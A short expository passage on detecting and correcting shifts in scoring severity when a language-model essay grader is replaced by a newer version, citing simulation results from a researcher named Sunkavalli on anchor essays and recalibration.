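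A developer can detect a change in severity by having both versions score the same essays. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift needed about 100. The developer can then recalibrate with new anchors. With 100 anchors, the false 133-point decline disappeared on average, and a single recalibration was usually within 13 points of the right offset. This requires scores from the old version, which a developer should store before switching because that version may become unavailable. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, when the provider withdrew it from accounts like his.
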